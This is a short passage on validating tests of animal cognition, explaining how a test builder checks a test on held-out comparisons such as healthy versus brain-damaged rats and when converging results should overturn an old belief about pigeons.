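The builder then needs to try the successful version on comparisons that were not used to choose it, such as healthy rats against rats with brain damage on a task that requires spatial memory. If it fails, the builder should doubt the test again. But if several independently built tests pass such trials and all contradict an old belief about pigeons, the belief is probably wrong.
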